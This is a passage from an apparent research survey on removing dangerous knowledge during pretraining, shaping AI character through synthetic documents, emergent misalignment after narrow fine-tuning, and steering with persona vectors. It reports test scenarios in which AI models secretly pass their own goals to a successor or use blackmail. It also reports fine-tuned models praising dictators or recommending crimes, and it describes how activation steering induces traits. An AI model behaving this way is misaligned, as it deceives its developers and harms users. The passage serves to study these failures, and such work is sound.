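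Filtering also leaves general abilities such as reading intact, so a model can still use facts it lacks if the prompt supplies them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its activations on harmful subjects, prevented models from using the abstracts in this way. Combining it with filtering protected against more kinds of test than either did alone, but no combination withstood all of them.

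O'Brien and colleagues also trained the models on documents containing false biology during midtraining, hoping that the wrong facts would block the right ones. This didn't work, and the documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The team suspects it failed because they altered each document separately, so the documents never described a consistent false world. Slocum and colleagues, who did implant false claims successfully, built all their documents around one detailed account.

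Filtering seems to work less well against tendencies such as toxic language. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model learns precise facts from a small set of documents, but needs no special knowledge to be rude or to try to comply with a harmful request. This explanation is reasonable, but they did not test it directly.

### Filtering individual tokens

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole document, even if only one sentence contains the unwanted knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it while preserving biology. In an article about growing vegetables indoors, for instance, their method can leave out a phrase about food poisoning and keep the rest. It either hides the medical tokens from the model or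 lets the model read them without training it to predict them.

They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and compared filtered models with unfiltered ones that had the same loss on medical text. The compute slowdown is how many times more training compute the filtered model used. For the largest models, it was more than 7,000 when they hid tokens and about 30 when they filtered documents.

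These slowdown figures are large partly because loss falls slowly as computation grows. If loss were proportional to computation to the power −0.05, a 7,000-fold slowdown would raise it by about 56 per cent, and a 30-fold slowdown by about 19 per cent. The effect on the model's answers was still substantial, since the model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

The slowdown measures how little the model learned in pretraining, not how hard it is to teach the model medicine later. Rathi and Radford tested that separately, by counting the tokens of medical text each model needed to match the unfiltered one. At the largest size, the model trained with hidden tokens needed 13 times as many as a model unlearned with RMU, and the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many. By this measure, hiding tokens was about nine times as durable as document filtering, a much smaller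 advantage than it had in slowdown.

Leaving out medical knowledge did not make the models harder to control. After training to refuse medical questions, the model with hidden tokens refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing other requests notably more often. The document-filtered model, however, refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

### Planning for removal during pretraining

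Filters make mistakes, and a model can learn from the text they miss. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, therefore kept the unwanted text in training but confined what the model learned from it. They reserved some attention heads and hidden units for one subject, let text labelled with that subject update only those parts, and set those parts to zero after training. Unlabelled text on the subject also mostly updated the reserved parts, presumably because those parts already handled it best.

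They used this method to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-weight model trained on Wikipedia. The model then needed 92 million tokens of retraining to match an ordinary model's loss on biology, compared with 13 million after RMU and 85 to 92 million after filtering. The method made the model learn other subjects about 6 per cent less efficiently.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave each sensitive subject its own small module, so that a developer could switch different subjects on for different users. As models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights, filtering sensitive subjects out of the training data had a growing effect on those subjects and little effect on others. Switching off a module closely matched the effect of filtering.

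Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with active suppression. They removed the most medical fifth of the pretraining text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that raised the model's loss on some of the removed documents. They then counted the millions of medical tokens each model needed to match an unfiltered model's loss on medical papers:

| Weights | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | DETER |
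|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, DETER required about 20 times as much retraining as document filtering, with little change in loss on general text. Biology suffered more than other subjects, but less than medicine. (The token counts are not comparable with those of Shilov and colleagues, who used different data, models and training settings.)

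A model's medical loss before retraining was a poor guide to how durable the suppression was. Optimisers such as AdamW keep running averages of past gradients. When ordinary training and suppression shared these averages, medical loss was far higher at the end of pretraining, but nearly all of the extra loss disappeared within the first few steps of retraining. Keeping the averages separate gave comparable or better durability and harmed the model's performance on biology much less.

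Glarou and Jaggi do not know why suppression during pretraining lasts longer than suppression afterwards. They pretrained each model with only one random seed and studied only medicine. Every model eventually matched the unfiltered one on medical papers, and even the largest DETER model needed only 2.09 million tokens to do so, or 0.01 per cent of its pretraining.

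## Changing a model's character and values

O'Brien and colleagues suspected that filtering pretraining data works better against precise facts than against tendencies such as rudeness. A model's character consists largely of such tendencies, such as whether it flatters users or deceives them to reach a goal. Adding a small amount of pretraining text can change these tendencies, and fine-tuning on a few thousand examples can change them greatly, sometimes by accident.

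### Pretraining on text about AI

Web text contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive or overpower people. A base model told to act as an AI assistant might imitate those systems. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) use the term "alignment prior" for the mix of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model produces under such a prompt. Aligned behaviour is roughly what a model's developers and users would want from it.

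To test whether text about AI affects this prior, they compared four models with 6.9 billion weights, each trained on about 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion of midtraining data. They trained one model on ordinary data. For another, they removed nearly all discussion of AI by replacing 9.3 per cent of the pretraining documents. They trained the other two on the ordinary data plus about 1 per cent of synthetic documents, such as news articles and film plots, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI chooses the misaligned action in one model's documents and the aligned action in the other's, and the documents explain why it rejects the alternative.

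The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its own successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly give it the model's own. The team asked each question in eight ways, using four wordings and both orders of the options, and averaged the results. They based 2,671 of the questions on articles and podcasts, and had written synthetic documents about the situations in those questions. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

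On the article questions, the baseline model chose the misaligned action 45 per cent of the time, the filtered model 31 per cent, the model with negative documents 51 per cent and the model with positive documents 9 per cent. On the textbook questions, positive documents lowered the rate from 40 to 6 per cent, while negative documents made no difference.

Random choice would give 50 per cent, and so would always picking the first option. The baseline model also had the strongest tendency to favour an option because of its position, so its 45 per cent looks more like a lack of settled preference than a preference for misbehaving. The 9 per cent shows a clear preference for behaving well, although the documents closely resembled the test. Two collections of fiction about well-behaved AI characters helped much less.

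### What survived post-training

Tice and colleagues then gave every model the same post-training, first on over two million example conversations and then with preference training. They also tried adding the synthetic documents only in midtraining, or only in the final billion tokens of training, half of which were synthetic. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action on the article questions. For the last column, the models had a system prompt with instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless.

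| Synthetic documents | Base model | After post-training | After post-training, with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Positive, throughout | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Positive, midtraining only | 6% | 24% | 14% |
| Positive, final billion tokens | 1% | 15% | 9% |
| Negative, throughout | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Negative, midtraining only | 67% | 45% | 42% |
| Negative, final billion tokens | 74% | 46% | 43% |

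Midtraining used less than a tenth as many positive documents as the full treatment. It still achieved about four fifths of the improvement with the prompt, but only half without it.

The results for negative documents are hard to explain if models simply imitate the descriptions of AI in their training data. When these documents were added throughout pretraining, the post-trained model made misaligned choices 21 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the baseline. Adding them late made the model's behaviour worse. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. They also found that the base model's misaligned choices fell early in midtraining, while it was still being trained on negative documents, and could not explain why. They trained each model only once, so some of these differences could be due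 to chance.

The effects lasted through further harmless training. The team fine-tuned the finished models on about 730 million tokens of Python and multiple-choice questions, and the rates stayed roughly where post-training had left them. This is close to the test that Ji and colleagues' work on elasticity lacked, because the new data did not teach the old behaviour. Even the model with negative documents throughout, whose rate had fallen from 51 to 27 per cent in post-training, did not drift back.

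OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a less encouraging test on a larger model, similar in size to the company's o4-mini. The team trained one copy on 340 million tokens of the positive documents, another on the same amount of the negative ones, and a third on neither. All three then had the same reasoning training, including reinforcement learning, but no safety training. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, with smaller gaps. On more varied conversations, the positive and negative copies mostly scored alike, and both did at least as well as the third copy. On agentic tasks, average scores did not differ significantly.

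One possible explanation is that both sets of documents made the subject of alignment more prominent, whichever choice the AI in them made. The experiment shows that a large effect on questions resembling the documents can disappear in more realistic situations. It tested only one kind of document at one point in training, so it does not rule out that pretraining text can shape character.

### Emergent misalignment

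Fine-tuning can change a model's character even when the training examples do not mention character. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with code that contained security flaws the requests had not asked for. Afterwards, the model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

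They had another model rate each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives their rates of misaligned answers as 20 per cent on eight selected questions and 6 per cent on a set of 48 chosen in advance. Training on secure code did not have this effect. Training on the same insecure code mostly did not have it either when the user had asked for the code for a security course, so the insecure code alone could not explain the change.

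Other teams have reproduced the effect many times. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Between 17 and 35 per cent of the models' answers to the eight questions were misaligned. After training on good advice in the same fields, at most one answer in 240 was misaligned. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found the effect after training on bad advice about subjects from car maintenance to mathematics. It appeared in mild form when a quarter of the health advice was wrong, but with code the share had to reach three quarters.

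The size of the effect is much less certain than its existence. When Nadaf repeated the original comparison on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, training on insecure code produced 1.8 to 5.2 per cent misaligned answers, and training on the educational version produced 4.5 to 8.0 per cent. In the original comparison, insecure code had produced the higher rate. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that changing the judge or the scoring threshold substantially changes the misalignment rate for the same answers.

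### Selecting a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation. To predict text well, a base model has to predict what many kinds of people and fictional characters would say. Post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, the assistant. On this account, each post-training example is evidence about who the assistant is, and training on it makes the model's answers more like those of someone who would write that example.

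A calculation shows how training on flawed code could affect a model's behavior on other subjects. Suppose the model initially gives odds of 999 to 1 that the assistant is careful rather than a saboteur, and that a saboteur is three times as likely to write a given piece of flawed code. Ten such examples multiply the odds of a saboteur by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, making a saboteur about 59 times as likely as a careful assistant. Since a saboteur would also give bad advice about money or politics, the effect could extend beyond code. But if the user asked for flawed code for a class, both characters would be equally likely to write it, and the odds would not change.

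Gradient descent does not literally carry out this calculation, but it could have a similar result if pretraining has already built strong features for malicious characters, since strengthening an existing feature is often the quickest way to lower the loss. The same account also applies to stranger cases, such as a model trained to use archaic bird names that also gave the number of U.S. states as 38, as if it were still the nineteenth century.

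Wang and colleagues looked for such features in GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many directions, only a few of which are active at once. They trained the autoencoder on activations from pretraining text, then looked for directions that became more active after GPT-4o was fine-tuned on bad advice. One of the strongest, which they named the "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding this direction to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations suppressed such answers.

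Using reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for wrong answers also produced the effect. A reward is a single number and contains no description of a villain, so the model presumably already had some representation of one. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes referred to itself as having a "bad boy" persona.

Vetter and colleagues found similar features in their open models. In Gemma 3 27B, adding one of them made 62 per cent of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35 per cent after fine-tuning. Features chosen at random had almost no effect. They then searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same material did. The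 format may have mattered because a story about a villain is not strong evidence about the assistant. The answers' machine-written style could also have contributed.

Nadaf tested whether the model needs such a representation to become misaligned. He gave a Qwen model identical answers after two prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious, and recorded how its activations differed. Four directions out of 5,120 captured much of the difference in each of four subjects, and these directions overlapped heavily between subjects. Removing them from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. However, removing these directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself. The training therefore relied on them, but they may carry more than the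 broad change in character.

### Rival explanations

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) argues that the model does not switch to an evil character. The researchers used the model's activations before fine-tuning to measure how far 822 ordinary prompts were from the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning, the model gave more harmful answers to prompts that were closer to the data. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. When the researchers instead used a prompt to give a model an evil persona, harmfulness did not depend on distance in this way.

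The form of the data mattered too. Rewriting bad medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, reduced misalignment by about half on average. Li and colleagues also compared the directions in which different datasets had moved the activations. In an Olmo model, the directions for medical and financial advice were similar (cosine similarity 0.77), but those for medical advice and insecure code were almost perpendicular. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned.

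This is good evidence against a single evil character that takes over everywhere, but weaker evidence against selection among several characters, each more likely in some contexts than others. Wang and colleagues had already found that different datasets strengthen different features, and that models trained on insecure code misbehave in different ways from those trained on bad advice. The neural tangent kernel also gives reason to expect a lesson to spread to similar inputs. Both accounts may be right, because a representation of character could be part of what makes two prompts similar.

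*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes instead that narrow fine-tuning erodes the model's earlier safety training. This probably isn't the main cause, because when Wang and colleagues repeated their experiments on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, fine-tuning on bad advice made it about as misaligned as it made the ordinary version.

### How quickly the change reverses

Wang and colleagues used only about 120 examples of secure code to bring the insecure-code model's misalignment score down to 0.1 per cent. A similar amount of correct health advice brought it down to 0.5 per cent. The model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code, so the broad misalignment was easier to remove than the habit of writing insecure code.

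In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples also seemed to restore a misaligned model almost at once, but this apparent recovery was largely an effect of differences in answer length. Once the researchers removed these differences, they could repeatedly make models misaligned and aligned again, and neither state was very durable.

### Persona vectors

Researchers can also change a model's character without training it, by adding a vector to its activations. This is called activation steering. In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced an automatic way to find suitable vectors, which they called persona vectors. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the method, which works roughly as follows:

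1. Start from a description of a trait, such as sycophancy, and prompt the model to give some answers that show the trait and others that do not.
2. Record the activations for both groups of answers at each layer.
3. Subtract the averages: v = mean(h with the trait) − mean(h without it), where h is the activation vector.
4. Keep the vector from the layer where steering has the strongest effect.

While the model writes an answer, software replaces h with h + αv. A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it. Researchers can also use v to monitor the trait, because the dot product of v and h indicates how strongly the trait is present. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) uses both techniques in economic games, where researchers can check whether steering a model towards a trait also changes its choices, such as how much money to give away.

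Steering leaves the original weights unchanged, but a model deployed with steering always on would compute a different function. Adding the same vector at every token is equivalent to changing a constant vector in one layer. In Nadaf's Qwen model, this would change only 5,120 numbers.

According to *VSPO* (2026), the effects of steering depend heavily on how researchers build the vector and on which layer and strength they choose, and one vector may affect several traits. If a vector of length 1 for sycophancy has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the direction for humour, adding ten times the vector also moves the activation by 3 in the humour direction. Strong steering can also make answers incoherent, so both Wang's and Vetter's teams limited the strength to keep incoherent answers at or below 10 per cent. Even within that limit, the model's other abilities may be damaged, since a coherent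 answer can still be wrong. Moving activations in a straight line may cause some of this damage by taking them outside their normal range, as in Wurgaft and colleagues' work on weekdays.

### Training character through documents and explanations

If a model's answers depend on what it has learned about the assistant, developers should be able to change those answers by training the model on descriptions of the assistant. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model used German, although its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

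Anthropic uses this approach for Claude. It fine-tunes the model on synthetic documents consistent with Claude's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave and why. It also trains Claude on good answers to difficult questions and in varied reinforcement learning environments. Each of these steps reduced misaligned behaviour in unfamiliar situations designed to elicit it. Combining the constitutional documents with stories about an aligned AI cut this behaviour by more than a factor of three.

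Training on the test situations themselves was less reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on artificial scenarios of this kind and almost never used blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike those in its training.

Anthropic also applied reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness to several versions of a smaller model, and the versions that started out better aligned stayed better aligned throughout. In OpenAI's experiment, the advantage of positive documents largely disappeared. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because OpenAI used a different set of documents and its reinforcement learning rewarded only reasoning and correct answers.

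Documents can also change what a model learns from later examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of their intended behaviour, then fine-tuned them on examples of good conduct. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values if their documents discussed different specifications. Examples of conduct are usually compatible with several sets of values, and the earlier documents helped determine which set the model generalised to.

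### Whether pretraining limits the range of characters

These experiments show that pretraining does not fix a model's everyday character. A few thousand examples, or one added vector, can change its answers on many subjects. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* goes further, arguing that pretraining has only a minor influence on alignment because Claude mostly behaves like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be and not like an AI from science fiction. That argument concerns the character a model ends up with, but pretraining could still determine which characters later training can easily produce.

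Tice and colleagues tested this possibility when they fine-tuned all four of their models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. Every model became broadly misaligned, including the one whose pretraining data included positive documents, and none of the pretraining mixes gave consistent protection. A good alignment prior had changed the models' usual choices, but fine-tuning could still produce bad ones.

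The model pretrained on almost no text about AI also became misaligned, so the misalignment did not require stories about evil machines. Its pretraining data still included many human villains, so the result is compatible with fine-tuning selecting a character learned in pretraining. A stricter test would remove all villains from the pretraining data and repeat the fine-tuning. If the model learned to give bad medical advice but otherwise behaved well, that would be strong evidence that the broader misalignment depends on characters learned in pretraining.

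The evidence from internal features can't settle this, because most of it comes from models already trained as assistants. Nadaf acknowledges that the directions he found might have formed during post-training, and Vetter and colleagues had to search a substitute for the models' real pretraining data. Even if the features do come from pretraining, later training could combine them into a character that no text describes, much as reinforcement learning can combine familiar steps into a solution the base model would almost never reach. Marks and colleagues leave open how much of an assistant's behaviour its character explains, and whether this will change as developers train models for longer after pretraining.
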